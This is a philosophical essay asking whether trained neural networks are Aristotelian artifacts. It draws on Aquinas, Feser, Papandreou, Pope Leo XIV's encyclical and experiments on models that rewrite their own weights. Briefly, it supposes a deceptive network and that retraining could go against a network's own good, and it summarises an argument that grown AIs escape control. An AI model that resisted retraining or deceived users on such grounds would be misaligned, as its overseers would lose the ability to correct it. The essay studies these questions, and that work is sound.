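# Whether Trained Neural Networks Are Artifacts in the Aristotelian Sense

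## Artifacts in Aristotle, and how networks are trained

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers, rather than a programmer. Many people who work with such networks, and now a pope, say that they are grown more than built. Does that mean they are not artifacts in the sense that Thomas Aquinas adopted from Aristotle?

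Aristotle (384–322 BC) divided things into those that have a nature of their own, such as trees and dogs, and those made by skill, such as beds and coats. Aquinas (about 1225–1274), a Dominican friar, commented on Aristotle's text passage by passage and made the division part of Catholic philosophy. Thomists, the philosophers and theologians who work from his thought, still use it. In this tradition, "art" (Greek *techne*, Latin *ars*) means the skilled knowledge of how to make or produce something, so carpentry, medicine and shipbuilding are arts as much as painting is. An artifact, in Thomist usage, is a thing that art produces, whose form is accidental and whose end comes from a maker or user. "Form", "accidental" and "end" are technical terms that are easiest to explain after the idea of a nature.

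### What it is to have a nature

In the *Physics*, Aristotle says that animals and their parts, plants, and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) exist by nature. Each has in itself a source of change and rest, where the change may be movement from place to place, growth or shrinkage, or a change of quality. A bed or a coat has no such source as a bed or a coat, but only insofar as it happens to be made of natural stuff. Aquinas, in his commentary on the *Physics*, gives the example of a knife, which tends downward because it is iron, not because it is a knife.

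Aristotle then defines nature as a source or cause of change and rest in the thing to which it belongs primarily, in virtue of itself and not by coincidence. "Primarily" rules out cases like an animal falling off a cliff. The animal's weight explains the fall, but Aquinas points out that the weight belongs first to the heavy element in its body, not to the animal as an animal. "Not by coincidence" rules out cases like a doctor who cures himself. The art that heals him is in him, but he has it as a doctor, not as a patient, and it is a coincidence that he is both, since doctor and patient are usually different people.

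Natural things also need outside help to change. An acorn needs rain and sun, and a child needs parents. In *A First Glance at St. Thomas Aquinas*, the American Thomist Ralph McInerny admits that every change, natural or artificial, has some cause other than the thing that changes, so calling art an "extrinsic" source seems to tell us little. He finds the difference in the material. In a natural change, the matter has within it a capacity for the new form, as an acorn has for becoming an oak. Boards have no such capacity of their own for becoming a house. Aquinas likewise says in his commentary that a "natural potency" in the matter makes a change natural, and that the making of artifacts is not natural because their matter lacks it. So the amount of outside work on a thing does not by itself show whether the result is natural or artificial. That depends on whether the material already had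 a natural capacity for the result.

Aristotle also holds that nature works toward ends, and he defends this against a rival view. On that view, rain falls because vapour rises and cools, and the corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall in order that the corn may grow. Likewise, front teeth come up sharp and back teeth broad by necessity. Animals that happen to have a workable set of parts survive, and the rest die out, as the early philosopher Empedocles supposed of his oxen with human faces. Aristotle replies that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, that coincidences do not, and that whatever is not a coincidence is for an end. His argument does not exclude natural selection, which gives regular results without anything aiming at them. The American philosopher Edward Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, answers for the Thomists that biology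 cannot eliminate the notion of an end, and that if naturalism has no room for ends, this counts against naturalism. The whole Aristotelian scheme depends on this large commitment to ends in nature.

Aristotle adds that nature's lack of deliberation is no objection, because art does not deliberate either. Aquinas explains that a harpist who stopped to think before each chord would look like a beginner. Aristotle says that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature. Aquinas goes further, describing nature as a divine art impressed on things, as though a shipbuilder could give the timbers the means to move themselves into the form of a ship. On his account, nature and art seem to differ only in that nature is a source inside the thing and art is a source outside it.

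### The four causes and the two kinds of form

Aristotle says that people know a thing when they have grasped the "why" of it, and that there are four kinds of answer to a "why". For a house, these are the bricks and beams (the matter), the arrangement that makes them a house (the form), the builder (the source of the change, later called the efficient cause), and shelter (the end, for the sake of which the rest happens). Causes need not be objects; for example, the form of the octave is the ratio 2:1, and the end of a walk may be health. Aristotle also wants the most precise cause in each case. A man builds because he is a builder, and he is a builder because he has the art of building, so strictly speaking that art is the source of the house.

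In natural things, three of Aristotle's four causes (the formal, efficient and final) often coincide. A human being begets a human being, so the efficient cause is the same in kind as the form, and growth is directed toward the mature form. In a house the three are distinct, since the builder is not a house and the shelter is for somebody else.

The view that physical things consist of matter and form in this way is called hylomorphism. Aquinas gave a sharper account of form in *De principiis naturae*, a short treatise on the principles of nature. He starts from two ways of coming to be. A man may come into existence, or a man who already exists may turn white. The form that makes the matter exist as a human being is a substantial form. The whiteness is an accidental form, which means that it is added to something that already exists.

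Aquinas distinguishes substantial from accidental forms by asking whether the matter depends on the form for its existence or the form depends on what it belongs to. The matter of a man exists through its form, whereas whiteness exists through the man. The bronze of a statue exists before the sculptor shapes it and does not depend on the shape for its existence, so the shape is an accidental form. Aquinas concludes that all artificial forms are accidental, because art works only on what nature has already brought into existence. Anna Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, illustrate this with his example of a saw. The smith chooses iron because it is hard enough to cut, and the form of the saw is not responsible for that hardness. In an animal, by contrast, the substantial form makes every part the kind of part it is, including the flesh and bone. Aquinas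 qualifies the rule elsewhere, allowing that art can use natural powers to bring about a substantial form, as a baker arguably does with bread.

### The hammock and the three marks of an artifact

In Feser's example, Tarzan ties living liana vines into a hammock to nap in. The vines are natural things, but the hammock is an artifact, even though it consists only of vines. Feser gives three ways to draw this distinction, all of which Thomists use.

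One mark of an artifact is that its source of change lies outside it. When Tarzan ties living vines into a hammock, the vines still sink roots, draw up water and climb toward the light on their own, but the hammock keeps its shape only as long as he reties what comes loose and prunes what grows out of place. In an earlier post, Feser (2014) remarks that the vines will tend to lose the arrangement if left to themselves, and that Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artifacts is at bottom the one between substantial and accidental form.

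The next mark, having a substantial form, needs a practical test. Feser's test is whether a thing's powers are irreducible. A thing has a substantial form if it has properties and causal powers that are not simply the sum of those of its parts. The vine's powers, he holds, are more than the sum of what its cells and molecules can do. The hammock's powers derive entirely from the strength of the vines and Tarzan's intention to lie in them.

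In the best-known wording of the test, by the Aquinas interpreter Eleonore Stump, a whole is emergent, and so a candidate for being a substance, if its properties and powers are not simply the sum of those its constituents have individually, outside the configuration. Marmodoro and Page object that this admits far too many things. A compass, an astrolabe and a computer can all do things that none of their loose parts can do, and Aquinas would have called them artifacts. Stump herself noticed the problem with styrofoam, which is a product of human design but seems closer to water than to an axe in terms of emergence.

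A stricter test would require powers that do not follow even from the parts and their arrangement together. The computer fails this test, as a Thomist would want, but a biologist may say that the vine fails too, because its powers follow from its cells arranged as they are in a living vine. Anyone who uses irreducible powers to settle the status of a neural network therefore has to specify whether they mean the loose version, which admits machines, or the strict one, which puts plants in doubt.

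The remaining mark of an artifact is an end imposed from outside. A vine's roots grow down for the sake of the vine's own life, but Tarzan gives the vines the end of holding up a sleeper when he makes them into a hammock. Feser contrasts both the living vine and the hammock with a mere heap. If the abandoned hammock rots and falls into a pile that happens to hold back water, the pile works like a dam, but no one gave it that end and it has none of its own. He classes computers with the hammock.

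### Where a thing came from, and how it behaves

The marks are standard, but they can be disputed even as readings of Aristotle. Marilù Papandreou (2023), in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, a chapter of her book on his theory of artefacts, argues that they conflate how a thing came to be, by nature or by art, with what governs its behaviour once it exists. She says Aristotle uses the second to distinguish natural things from artefacts, and that he had a reason to separate the two. In Plato's *Timaeus* a divine craftsman makes the whole cosmos, so if origin settled the matter, anyone who took that story seriously would have to call every tree and animal an artefact.

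Papandreou gives examples of natural things made with art and of a non-natural thing made without it. A grower may use a good deal of art to bring a domestic olive into being, but the olive then lives the life of an olive, so it is natural. Ice made in a workshop is also natural, because it is still ice. Theriac, an ancient drug with dozens of ingredients, would hardly ever come about without a skilled maker, yet Papandreou counts it as natural because it is a uniform mixture with a behaviour of its own. A swallow builds its nest by an inborn capacity, without art, but the nest is not a natural being because it has no inner source of behaviour.

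Machines are the hard case. Papandreou grants that they can go on moving by themselves, but still calls them clearly artificial because their ability to move comes from outside, for example from whoever built the mechanism. A source of motion that is inside a thing merely as in a container does not make the thing natural, or the Trojan horse would be a natural being. That seems right, but it is less clear that she is entitled to the argument about the builder, since it appeals to the ability's origin, and the olive's origin did not count against it. She can say that the machine, as a machine, has no inner source of motion in the full sense, but then the reason is not the builder, and she still needs to explain what it is. Trained networks raise the same problem.

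Papandreou also disputes the other two marks. Aristotle argues that since the products of art are for the sake of something, natural things must be too. She takes this to show that artifacts have intrinsic ends, because otherwise the argument could hardly carry over to nature. A Thomist can reply that the end is really in the product but comes from the maker. In the *Conclusions* to her book (2023), she also holds that artifacts have substantial forms but are not substances, because their parts stay what they were. The handle and wall of a mug, for example, are porcelain whether or not they belong to a mug. Marmodoro and Page instead read Aristotle as saying that artifacts *are* substances, though inferior ones, and think Aquinas departed from him here. The reviewer of Papandreou's book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (*Aristotle's ontology of artefacts*, 2024) asks why she relies so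 much on one criterion of substance and passes over others that scholars now take seriously. So "artifact in the Aristotelian sense" has a fairly settled meaning among Thomists, but scholars of Aristotle dispute its meaning. The Thomist meaning is the one that matters for most of the argument about AI.

It seems best, then, to apply four separate tests before seeking a single verdict, because the usual marks of an artifact tend to combine them. Did art produce the thing? Does its behaviour have an inner source? Is its form substantial? Is its end its own? On the Thomist reading, the tests give these results for the examples so far.

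| | Did art produce it? | Inner source of behaviour? | Substantial form? | End its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liana vine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hammock of vines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Domestic olive | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swallow's nest | No | No | No | No, the swallow's |

On Papandreou's reading, the hammock's last two entries would change. The olive and the nest show why the question about art cannot replace the other questions.

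### How training sets the weights

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. An image is represented by the brightness of its pixels, and a sentence by codes for its words or pieces of words. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others alone. Without a nonlinear function like this, many layers could do no more than a single one. The arrangement of units and connections is the architecture, and the weights determine what a given architecture does. Training usually starts from random weights, so the network's output is noise at first.

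To improve a network's outputs from noise, developers need the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The first and longest stage of training a language model uses ordinary text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on scores for the answers it produces.

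Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training then moves each weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate scales the size of the move. For example, in the smallest possible network, with one weight and one input, the output is the weight times the input, and the loss is the squared difference between output and target.

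- Start with a weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a target of 3.
- The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4.
- The gradient is 2 × (output − target) × input, so 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising the weight would lower the loss.
- With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3.
- The output is now 2.6, and the loss is (2.6 − 3)² = 0.16.

A second step takes the weight to 1.46 and the loss to 0.0064, and further steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first step would overshoot to a weight of 2.9, and the loss would rise from 4 to 7.84.

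Large networks have billions of weights, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more. The computer calculates a gradient for every weight in one pass, using the chain rule to work backward from the output, layer by layer. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples, adjusts the weights, and repeats this many thousands of times or more.

People choose the architecture, the examples, the loss, the learning rate, the rule for setting the random initial weights and when to stop training, but not the value of any particular weight or what a given unit inside the network comes to respond to. Two runs that differ only in their initial weights can end up with quite different weights and perform about equally well. In the toy case, a person could have solved 2 × weight = 3 and typed in 1.5. The developers of a language model cannot do this, because they know which outputs they want on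 the examples but not which weights would produce them. This is why researchers in interpretability try to find out what a trained network computes inside.

Aristotle's builder knows the form of the house before he starts building. The developers of a neural network have a goal, and they start and steer its training, but nobody has the resulting arrangement in mind beforehand. This is why people describe networks as grown. The lack of a prior plan does not settle whether the arrangement belongs to the network as a nature belongs to a vine, because a form nobody planned can still be accidental, like that of a heap.

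### What hangs on the answer

For Aristotle, a thing's end is its good, since "that for the sake of which" means what is best. Only a thing with a nature has an end strictly its own, and therefore a good of its own. A liana vine whose roots are cut is worse off as a vine, whether or not anyone minds. When a hammock sags, its user is worse off, because the hammock has no good of its own.

Michael Hanby, who teaches at the John Paul II Institute in Washington, states the contrast in *Things Beyond Our Control* (2022): "an artifact is not its own project, but its maker's". He still thinks it shameful to deface Michelangelo's Pietà or to misuse a craftsman's tools. Following the German philosopher Robert Spaemann, he allows artifacts a kind of selfhood, borrowed from the people who made them and care about them.

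If a trained network is an artifact in this sense, a network that deceives its users is defective only by the standard of what its makers or users wanted, and retraining it or switching it off deprives it of nothing. If it has a nature, some of what it tends toward is good for it whether or not that suits anyone, and retraining could go against that good. Papandreou's reading does not fit neatly into either case, since a house can have an intrinsic end, sheltering, yet it still sounds odd to say that a leak is bad for the house.

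Having a nature would not by itself give a network feelings or rights. A vine has a good of its own, yet few people think it wrong to prune one. A network would also need something such as sensation or reason before anyone owed it what people owe a dog or a human being.

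## The claim that AI is cultivated rather than built

Pope Leo XIV made this claim in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter). According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital that began modern Catholic social teaching. The Vatican released the new encyclical on 25 May. Much of it concerns work, private power, war and slavery, and Leo does not discuss AI itself until the third chapter.

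### Paragraphs 98 and 99

In paragraph 98, Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and that everyone, including the designers, has only a limited understanding of how it works. He writes that current systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers set up a framework in which the intelligence "grows" and do not design every detail. He puts all three words in quotation marks. He concludes that basic facts about these systems, such as their internal representations, are still unknown, and asks for more scientific research and for moral and spiritual discernment.

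Leo is much firmer in paragraph 99. He says that no single definition covers AI, but that people must not equate it with human intelligence, some of whose functions it imitates. He says that AI systems have no body, experiences or conscience. He grants that their learning can work very well, but describes it as "statistical adaptation" that "does not imply inner growth".

Leo writes in one paragraph that the intelligence "grows" and in the next that its learning involves no inner growth. These claims are consistent because by inner growth he means the way people let life shape them and grow over time through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity. An oak does not grow in that way either, so paragraph 99 distinguishes AI from human persons on grounds that also apply to an oak. Neither paragraph mentions artifacts, natures or substantial forms, and a reader could accept both without deciding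 whether a trained network has a nature in Aristotle's sense.

The paragraphs are harder to reconcile on another point, since it is unclear how Leo can be sure what these systems lack if their inner workings are unknown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *RTMH*, praises paragraph 98 as one of the encyclical's best statements, but objects that Leo goes on to exclude AI from the class of minds "mostly without argument". Edward Feser (2026) has an answer to complaints of this kind in *Leo XIV contra the new Babel*, where he says that the encyclical is not the place to rehearse the arguments against machine intelligence, which already fill a large literature. On his account, Leo aims to guide people who accept the conclusion.

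That seems fair as a point about encyclicals, but it does not answer the logical question. A better answer is that people can know what sort of thing something is without knowing how it works inside. For example, people know without opening a music box that it does not enjoy the tune, but only because they already know on other grounds that it is a machine. In paragraph 99, Leo gives the reason that AI systems lack the affective, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom, but this is also a claim about what sort of thing they are. The obvious independent ground for that claim would be that AI systems are artifacts, but paragraph 98 seems at first sight to put that classification in doubt.

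### Where the phrase came from

AI researchers were using the phrase before Leo did. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers must learn how AI models work internally before the models become very powerful. He wrote that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built" and that their internal mechanisms are "emergent rather than directly designed", and he compared the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. He also wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own creations work, and he called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". *Reflections on Dario Amodei's Urgency of Interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the saying comes from his co-founder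 Christopher Olah.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called the second chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". On the book's *Resources for Chapter 2* page, they say that AIs are code running on computers but are unlike handcrafted software, and they reject the idea that AI is "just another tool". A critic at the website Mind Matters (2025) sums up the book's argument in three steps: modern AI is grown, whoever grows something loses control over what it becomes, and the resulting minds will pursue goals of their own. The critic doubts that AIs are really grown. The second step is at least as doubtful, since a bonsai is grown under its owner's close control.

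Leo's drafters had probably seen Amodei's phrase, since the wording is so close. But Leo draws a different conclusion from it than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He calls AI systems "tools" in paragraph 99, and the next section is titled "a valuable tool that requires vigilance". The same premise therefore appears in one argument that AI is a tool and in another that it is not just a tool, which suggests that the premise is not enough to establish whether AI is just a tool.

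In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), a speech given at the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican, Olah contrasts AI with a bridge or an airplane. He says people understand an airplane because they designed every part of it and understand the physics that acts on it. AI models, however, "are grown, on a structure roughly modeled after the brain", and on a huge inheritance of human thought and speech. The Vatican's copy of the speech, *Address by Christopher Olah*, leaves out "roughly". The qualifier is worth keeping because the units of a network are very simplified versions of nerve cells.

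Olah is not consistent about the verb. A few sentences later he says that the models "are made from us, from our words", and he likens the work to bringing a fictional character to life, where people choose the character. He also reports that his team finds states inside the models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and says that he does not know what this means. Zvi goes too far in taking these remarks to contradict paragraph 99, because Olah leaves the question open and Leo could accept a functional likeness to joy as one more imitation.

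### Four things that "grown" can mean

People who call AI grown may mean that nobody specified its details, that nobody understands the result, that its structure arose during training, or that the system develops by a power of its own. Most writers mean two or three of these at once. Olah's airplane example, for instance, combines specifying the parts with understanding the whole. The four claims need to be distinguished because they bear differently on the definition of an artifact.

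Under the Aristotelian definition, art has to produce an artifact but need not settle every detail of it. A feltmaker wets wool and rubs it until the fibres lock together, without deciding where any fibre goes, and the resulting felt hat is still an artifact. A large network is therefore not disqualified merely because no one chose the value of any of its weights.

Nobody fully understands a large network, but that is different from nobody having specified it. No one typed in the value 1.46 in the one-weight network described earlier, yet anyone can see what that network does. Conversely, a company may run an old program that someone wrote line by line but no current employee understands. People's understanding of a thing can also change while the thing stays the same. If lack of understanding kept networks from being artifacts, a breakthrough in interpretability would turn a network into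 an artifact without changing its weights.

In some respects, the ignorance is not as new as Amodei suggests. Smiths hardened blades by quenching them for well over two thousand years before anyone could explain what quenching does to steel. But the smith knew the shape of the blade he wanted, and this difference favours Amodei, because the developers of a network do not know the arrangement of the weights, which is the form they are supposed to contribute as makers. Since art is a kind of knowledge, this raises the question of how much of the form a maker has to know.

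Amodei's word "emergent" can be confused with the same word in Stump's test for substances. Amodei uses it to describe how the mechanisms arose, meaning that they appeared in training and no one designed them directly. Stump uses it for a whole whose powers are not simply the sum of those of its parts. A felt hat is emergent in Amodei's sense, because its fibres lock together as it is made, but a Thomist has no reason to call it a substance. A process can end in an accidental form, as when a stream sorts gravel by size, or in a substantial one, as when an acorn becomes an oak, so one has to look at the result of training to learn which kind of form it produces.

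The remaining claim is that a network develops by a power of its own. Of the four claims, only this one conflicts with the definition of an artifact, because a thing with its own source of development toward its form has a nature, as an acorn does. Some descriptions of AI suggest that the same holds for networks. The Effective Altruism Forum post on Amodei's essay, for instance, describes models as learning to alter their own parameters. This is a loose account of training, because a separate program calculates and makes each change to the weights, and in ordinary training the weights stay fixed once developers stop running that program. A defender can reply that the calculation runs through the network's own units and weights, so the network contributes something to its own development. The defender would still need to argue that this contribution amounts to an inner source of change, since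 calling a network "grown" does not show that it does.

Leo probably does not mean that AI develops by a power of its own. His quotation marks and the phrase "statistical adaptation" count against that reading. In *The Encyclical and the Lab*, Stanislav Lvovsky, who disclaims any expertise in theology, reads paragraph 98 as a practical point about how little the trainers know, not a mystical claim about machine consciousness. Lvovsky says that people cultivate children, ecosystems and institutions without fully controlling them. Of these, only children are clearly natural substances. An institution has no nature in Aristotle's sense, so cultivating something does not show that it has one.

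### The reply that training is still art

Thomists have published little on paragraph 98. Feser quotes and defends paragraph 99, but he never discusses the claim that AI is cultivated in his long essay on the encyclical. In the National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’*, Catholics who work on AI mostly praised Leo's use of social principles such as solidarity and the common good. Zvi quotes one disappointed reader who had hoped for something closer to Thomist philosophy on AI. Thomists may see nothing to dispute in paragraph 98, which reads like a report of what scientists say.

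A general reply still follows from Thomist principles. People choose the matter, the method and the end of training, so training is a human art and the trained network is its product. The matter includes the training text, and the architecture and chips that people designed for the network. The method is gradient descent, with a loss and a learning rate that people set. The end is whatever the developers want the network for, such as answering questions. The optimizing program does the detailed work, but as a tool. Aquinas says in the *Summa Theologiae* that an axe cuts because it is sharp, but makes a couch only as the instrument of an art. Likewise, a Thomist can say, gradient descent lowers the loss because of how the mathematics works, but makes a chatbot only as the instrument of the developers.

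Leo's own text partly supports this reply. In paragraph 104, which Lvovsky discusses at length, Leo writes that every technical tool "embodies choices and priorities" through what it measures, ignores and optimizes. Lvovsky's example is a credit-scoring system that treats a postal code as a sign of reliability. If someone wrote that rule by hand, the choice is plainly human. In a trained system, the developers may have chosen only the repayment records and the loss function, and training may have produced the reliance on postal codes. The Thomist can say that this reliance is still the product of the developers' art, since they set up the process and decided to use the result. That seems right about responsibility, but it is less clear that responsibility for a result makes its form accidental, since a dog breeder is responsible for a puppy's bad hips and the puppy is not an artifact.

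The same difficulty affects the whole reply, because a grower of domestic olives also chooses the matter (this cutting, that soil), the method (grafting and pruning) and the end (oil). The olive is still natural on Papandreou's account. The reply therefore succeeds only on the first of the four tests, whether art produced the thing. To go further, the Thomist has to add that the olive cutting already had the power to become a tree, while the materials of a network had no such power to become a chatbot. This is Aquinas's point about natural potency, and it is plausible, but the Thomist has to show that it holds for networks.

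The reply thus depends on several premises that the remaining cases test:

- The materials of a network have no tendency of their own toward the trained arrangement.
- That arrangement is an accidental form, even though art can sometimes bring about a substantial one.
- Developers stand to a network as a builder stands to a house, and not as a farmer stands to a crop or a teacher to a pupil.
- People can produce something by art without knowing its form in advance.
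- The ends that a network serves come from its makers and users, even when its behaviour surprises them.
- A network has a definite form to classify, whether or not anyone interprets its numbers as a computation.

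## Antiphon's planted bed and change from within

Antiphon, a Greek thinker of the fifth century BC, proposed a thought experiment that helps with the question of whether a network's materials have any tendency toward the trained arrangement. Aristotle reports it in the *Physics*. If someone planted a wooden bed and the rotting wood somehow gained the power to send up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. Antiphon concluded that the bed's arrangement is incidental and that its real nature is the wood, which persists as the bed is made.

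Antiphon meant his argument to apply to everything. If wood is related to earth as the bed is related to wood, then earth is the real nature of wood, and the form of a tree is as incidental as the form of a bed. Some early philosophers did conclude that everything is really earth, or fire, or water. Aristotle accepts Antiphon's claim about beds but uses the same test against his claim about trees. If the bed's shape is mere art because a planted bed would not yield beds, then the shape of a man is his nature, because men do yield men. Aquinas says in his commentary that Antiphon was right that matter belongs to the nature of a thing, but wrong to treat every form as an accident.

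Reproduction is a sign of a nature, though, and does not define it. A mule is a natural thing, but it almost never has offspring. Conversely, a network's weights file can be copied perfectly with a single command, but so can a photo file, and in both cases a copying program makes the copy without regard to the content. It is more useful to ask what a thing does by its own powers when nobody is working on it.

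### Networks with fixed weights

The nearest equivalent to burying the bed is to stop all human work on a trained network and wait. The chips go on behaving as silicon and metal do, so they cool and, over the years, corrode. The memory cells that store the weights slowly lose their charge. Nothing in the machine maintains the trained pattern, which lasts only as long as people store and copy it. Likewise, the hammock's vines lose their arrangement once Tarzan stops retying them.

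A defender of the network can fairly object that a vine would also fail without water. So suppose the power stays on and the network keeps running. Developers usually release a language model with its weights fixed. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) calls such models "powerful but static" because they have no mechanism for adapting their weights to new tasks or facts. While the model runs, only the intermediate numbers that lead from a prompt to an answer change. The prompt starts this change, and the weights determine its course.

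Aquinas's example of the knife does not fully settle this case. The knife falls because it is iron, but silicon as silicon does not answer questions, so answering seems to belong to the network as a network. Answering is more like the knife's cutting, which belongs to it as a knife but needs someone to start it. An AI agent that works through a long task without further prompting is more like a clock, which runs for a long time once someone has wound it. In all of these cases the form, whether the knife's shape or the trained weights, stays as the makers left it.

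Aristotle's definition of nature covers rest as well as change, and a released network depends on people for its rest too. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on how released models might go on learning, explains why operators prefer to leave the weights alone. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals that all refer to one exact set of weights, and an operator that updates the weights loses that certification. The weights therefore stay the same because people need them to, not because the network has matured like a full-grown oak.

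### Networks that go on learning in use

A network that keeps learning after its release looks more like something that grows. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), each text in a stream permanently changes the model's weights. The model generates a short text that selects where in the network to make the update, and its training rewards selections that help it absorb new material without losing the old. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when learning from users' feedback helps a small model and when the model decays.

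The texts and feedback come from outside, but so does an acorn's water, so this does not rule out change from within. The question is whether the network uses what it takes in to develop toward a form of its own. In *Physics* II.8, Aristotle says that natural things move continuously from an inner principle to some completion, and that each kind tends toward the same end unless something impedes it. Two cuttings from one vine grow into the same kind of vine even in different soils, whereas two copies of one network that learn from different users drift apart, with no mature state that both are approaching. New learning can also weaken earlier learning. When Zweiger and colleagues had a model absorb one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, a common problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

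A defender can answer that human learning is also open-ended. Twins who grow up in Athens and Oslo will speak different languages, and nobody doubts that they have a nature. But the twins learn as part of a development that brings both of them to adulthood whichever language they hear. A network has no such development apart from its learning, because before training there is only an architecture and a set of random weights. The drift therefore seems to be better evidence against an inner end in the network than in the twins, though it is not conclusive. Separate training runs on the same data often reach similar abilities, which someone might call a shared completion. But those runs share their data, loss and architecture, all of which people chose.

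### The doctor who heals himself

The hardest cases are networks that take part in changing themselves. They can be compared to Aristotle's doctor who cures himself, since it is only a coincidence that the patient has the medical art.

The system that Zweiger and colleagues built, called SEAL, fits the example closely. It works in a loop:

- The model reads a short passage and writes out several implications of it.
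- An ordinary training program adjusts the model's weights on those implications.
- The adjusted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
- The score serves as a reward, so that the model learns to write the kind of text that led to the best scores.

Without any update, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Training on implications the model had written raised it to 39.7%, or 47.0% after the reward had improved how the model wrote them.

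The model thus supplies some of the material for its own change, but something else makes the change. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, describes how the model produces training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then uses to update the weights. People also decide what counts as an improvement. Zweiger and colleagues list as a limitation that every passage needs its own set of questions and answers.

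In SEAL, as in Aristotle's example, the "doctor" and the "patient" can also be separate, so the network that improves need not be the one that wrote the material it learns from. When GPT-4.1, a model made by OpenAI, wrote the implications instead, the score rose to 46.3%, almost as high as with SEAL's own. Zweiger and colleagues add that one could split the system into a teacher model that writes the material and a student model that learns from it.

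In a newer experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used no training program. They gave a language model with 27 billion weights a programming session in which it could read and alter those weights, and they blocked gradient descent. The model received its graded answers to practice problems, wrote code that changed the weights, and compared the edited version with the original on the same problems. Its main fault was that it often failed to stop writing, and on one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. Its best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. It withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. The smaller models of the same family either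 made no edit or made edits that ruined them.

Fan and colleagues compare the model to "a physician who falls ill and treats themself". Aristotle would take that comparison as a reason to deny that the change is natural, and some details of the experiment support him. The model that did the editing did not change during a session, because its edits went into a second set of weights. Every session started again from the original model, so no edited model ever went on to edit itself. In a further test, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one layer with noise in a copy of the model, which then solved nothing. The model's repair brought the copy back to 33.0% accuracy, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. They liken the copy to an injured animal that recovers, but the undamaged model diagnosed and repaired it, which is closer to a vet treating a dog than to a vine closing its own wound.

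In one respect, however, the model is a better candidate for a nature than the doctor is. A doctor's knowledge of medicine is separate from his infected foot, whereas the model's ability to write the repair depends on the same weights that it repairs. A defender could say that the art and the fault therefore belong to the model in the same respect, so it is no coincidence that they are found together. The defender could add that being able to separate helper and helped proves little, because a vine's healing is natural even if a gardener could have sealed the same cut.

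A stronger reason to call the union coincidental is that the model needed someone to give it access to its own weights, whereas a vine already has access to its own tissue. By itself, a language model produces text. Some of this model's text altered its weights only because Fan and colleagues had given it a programming session, tools and an editable copy of the weights. In an ordinary chat window, the same model can describe the repair but cannot carry it out.

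But developers could make that connection permanent. The model and its tools would then form one system that contains the means of its own change, and the question would be whether a human maker can give a product a nature.

### If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood

In *Physics* II.1 Aristotle uses a doctor who heals himself to illustrate what a nature is not, but in II.8 he calls the same example the best illustration of nature, writing "a doctor doctoring himself: nature is like that". The two passages are consistent if nature resembles an art that works on the thing that has it, except that in nature this is no coincidence. He makes the same point when he imagines the art of shipbuilding being in the wood, since the art would then belong to the wood as wood.

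Aquinas's comment that nature is a divine art placed in things implies that a thing can receive its inner source of change from someone else. Aquinas held both that natural things reach their ends through principles inside them and that things without knowledge cannot aim at an end unless some mind directs them. Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, explains how Aquinas combined these claims, which seem to conflict. His solution is that God directs things without knowledge by giving them their inner principles. A Thomist therefore cannot dismiss a network's powers simply because they came from its makers, since on this view every natural thing owes its powers to a maker.

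In *God is an Artificer*, Simon Gaine, a Dominican theologian at Oxford, draws out this consequence in a reply to Feser. Feser had written, against William Paley, that natural objects are not a kind of artifact and that God therefore does not relate to them as an artificer. Paley, an English clergyman, argued for God's existence by comparing living things to watches, and Feser objects that this comparison turns organisms into machines whose ends come from outside. Gaine agrees about Paley but thinks Feser goes too far. He quotes Aquinas's statement in the *Summa Theologiae* that all natural things are in a certain way "the artefacts of God himself". The phrase is an analogy, since a human maker rearranges existing material and gives it an accidental form, whereas God gives a thing its whole being, including its substantial form and the ends that go with it.

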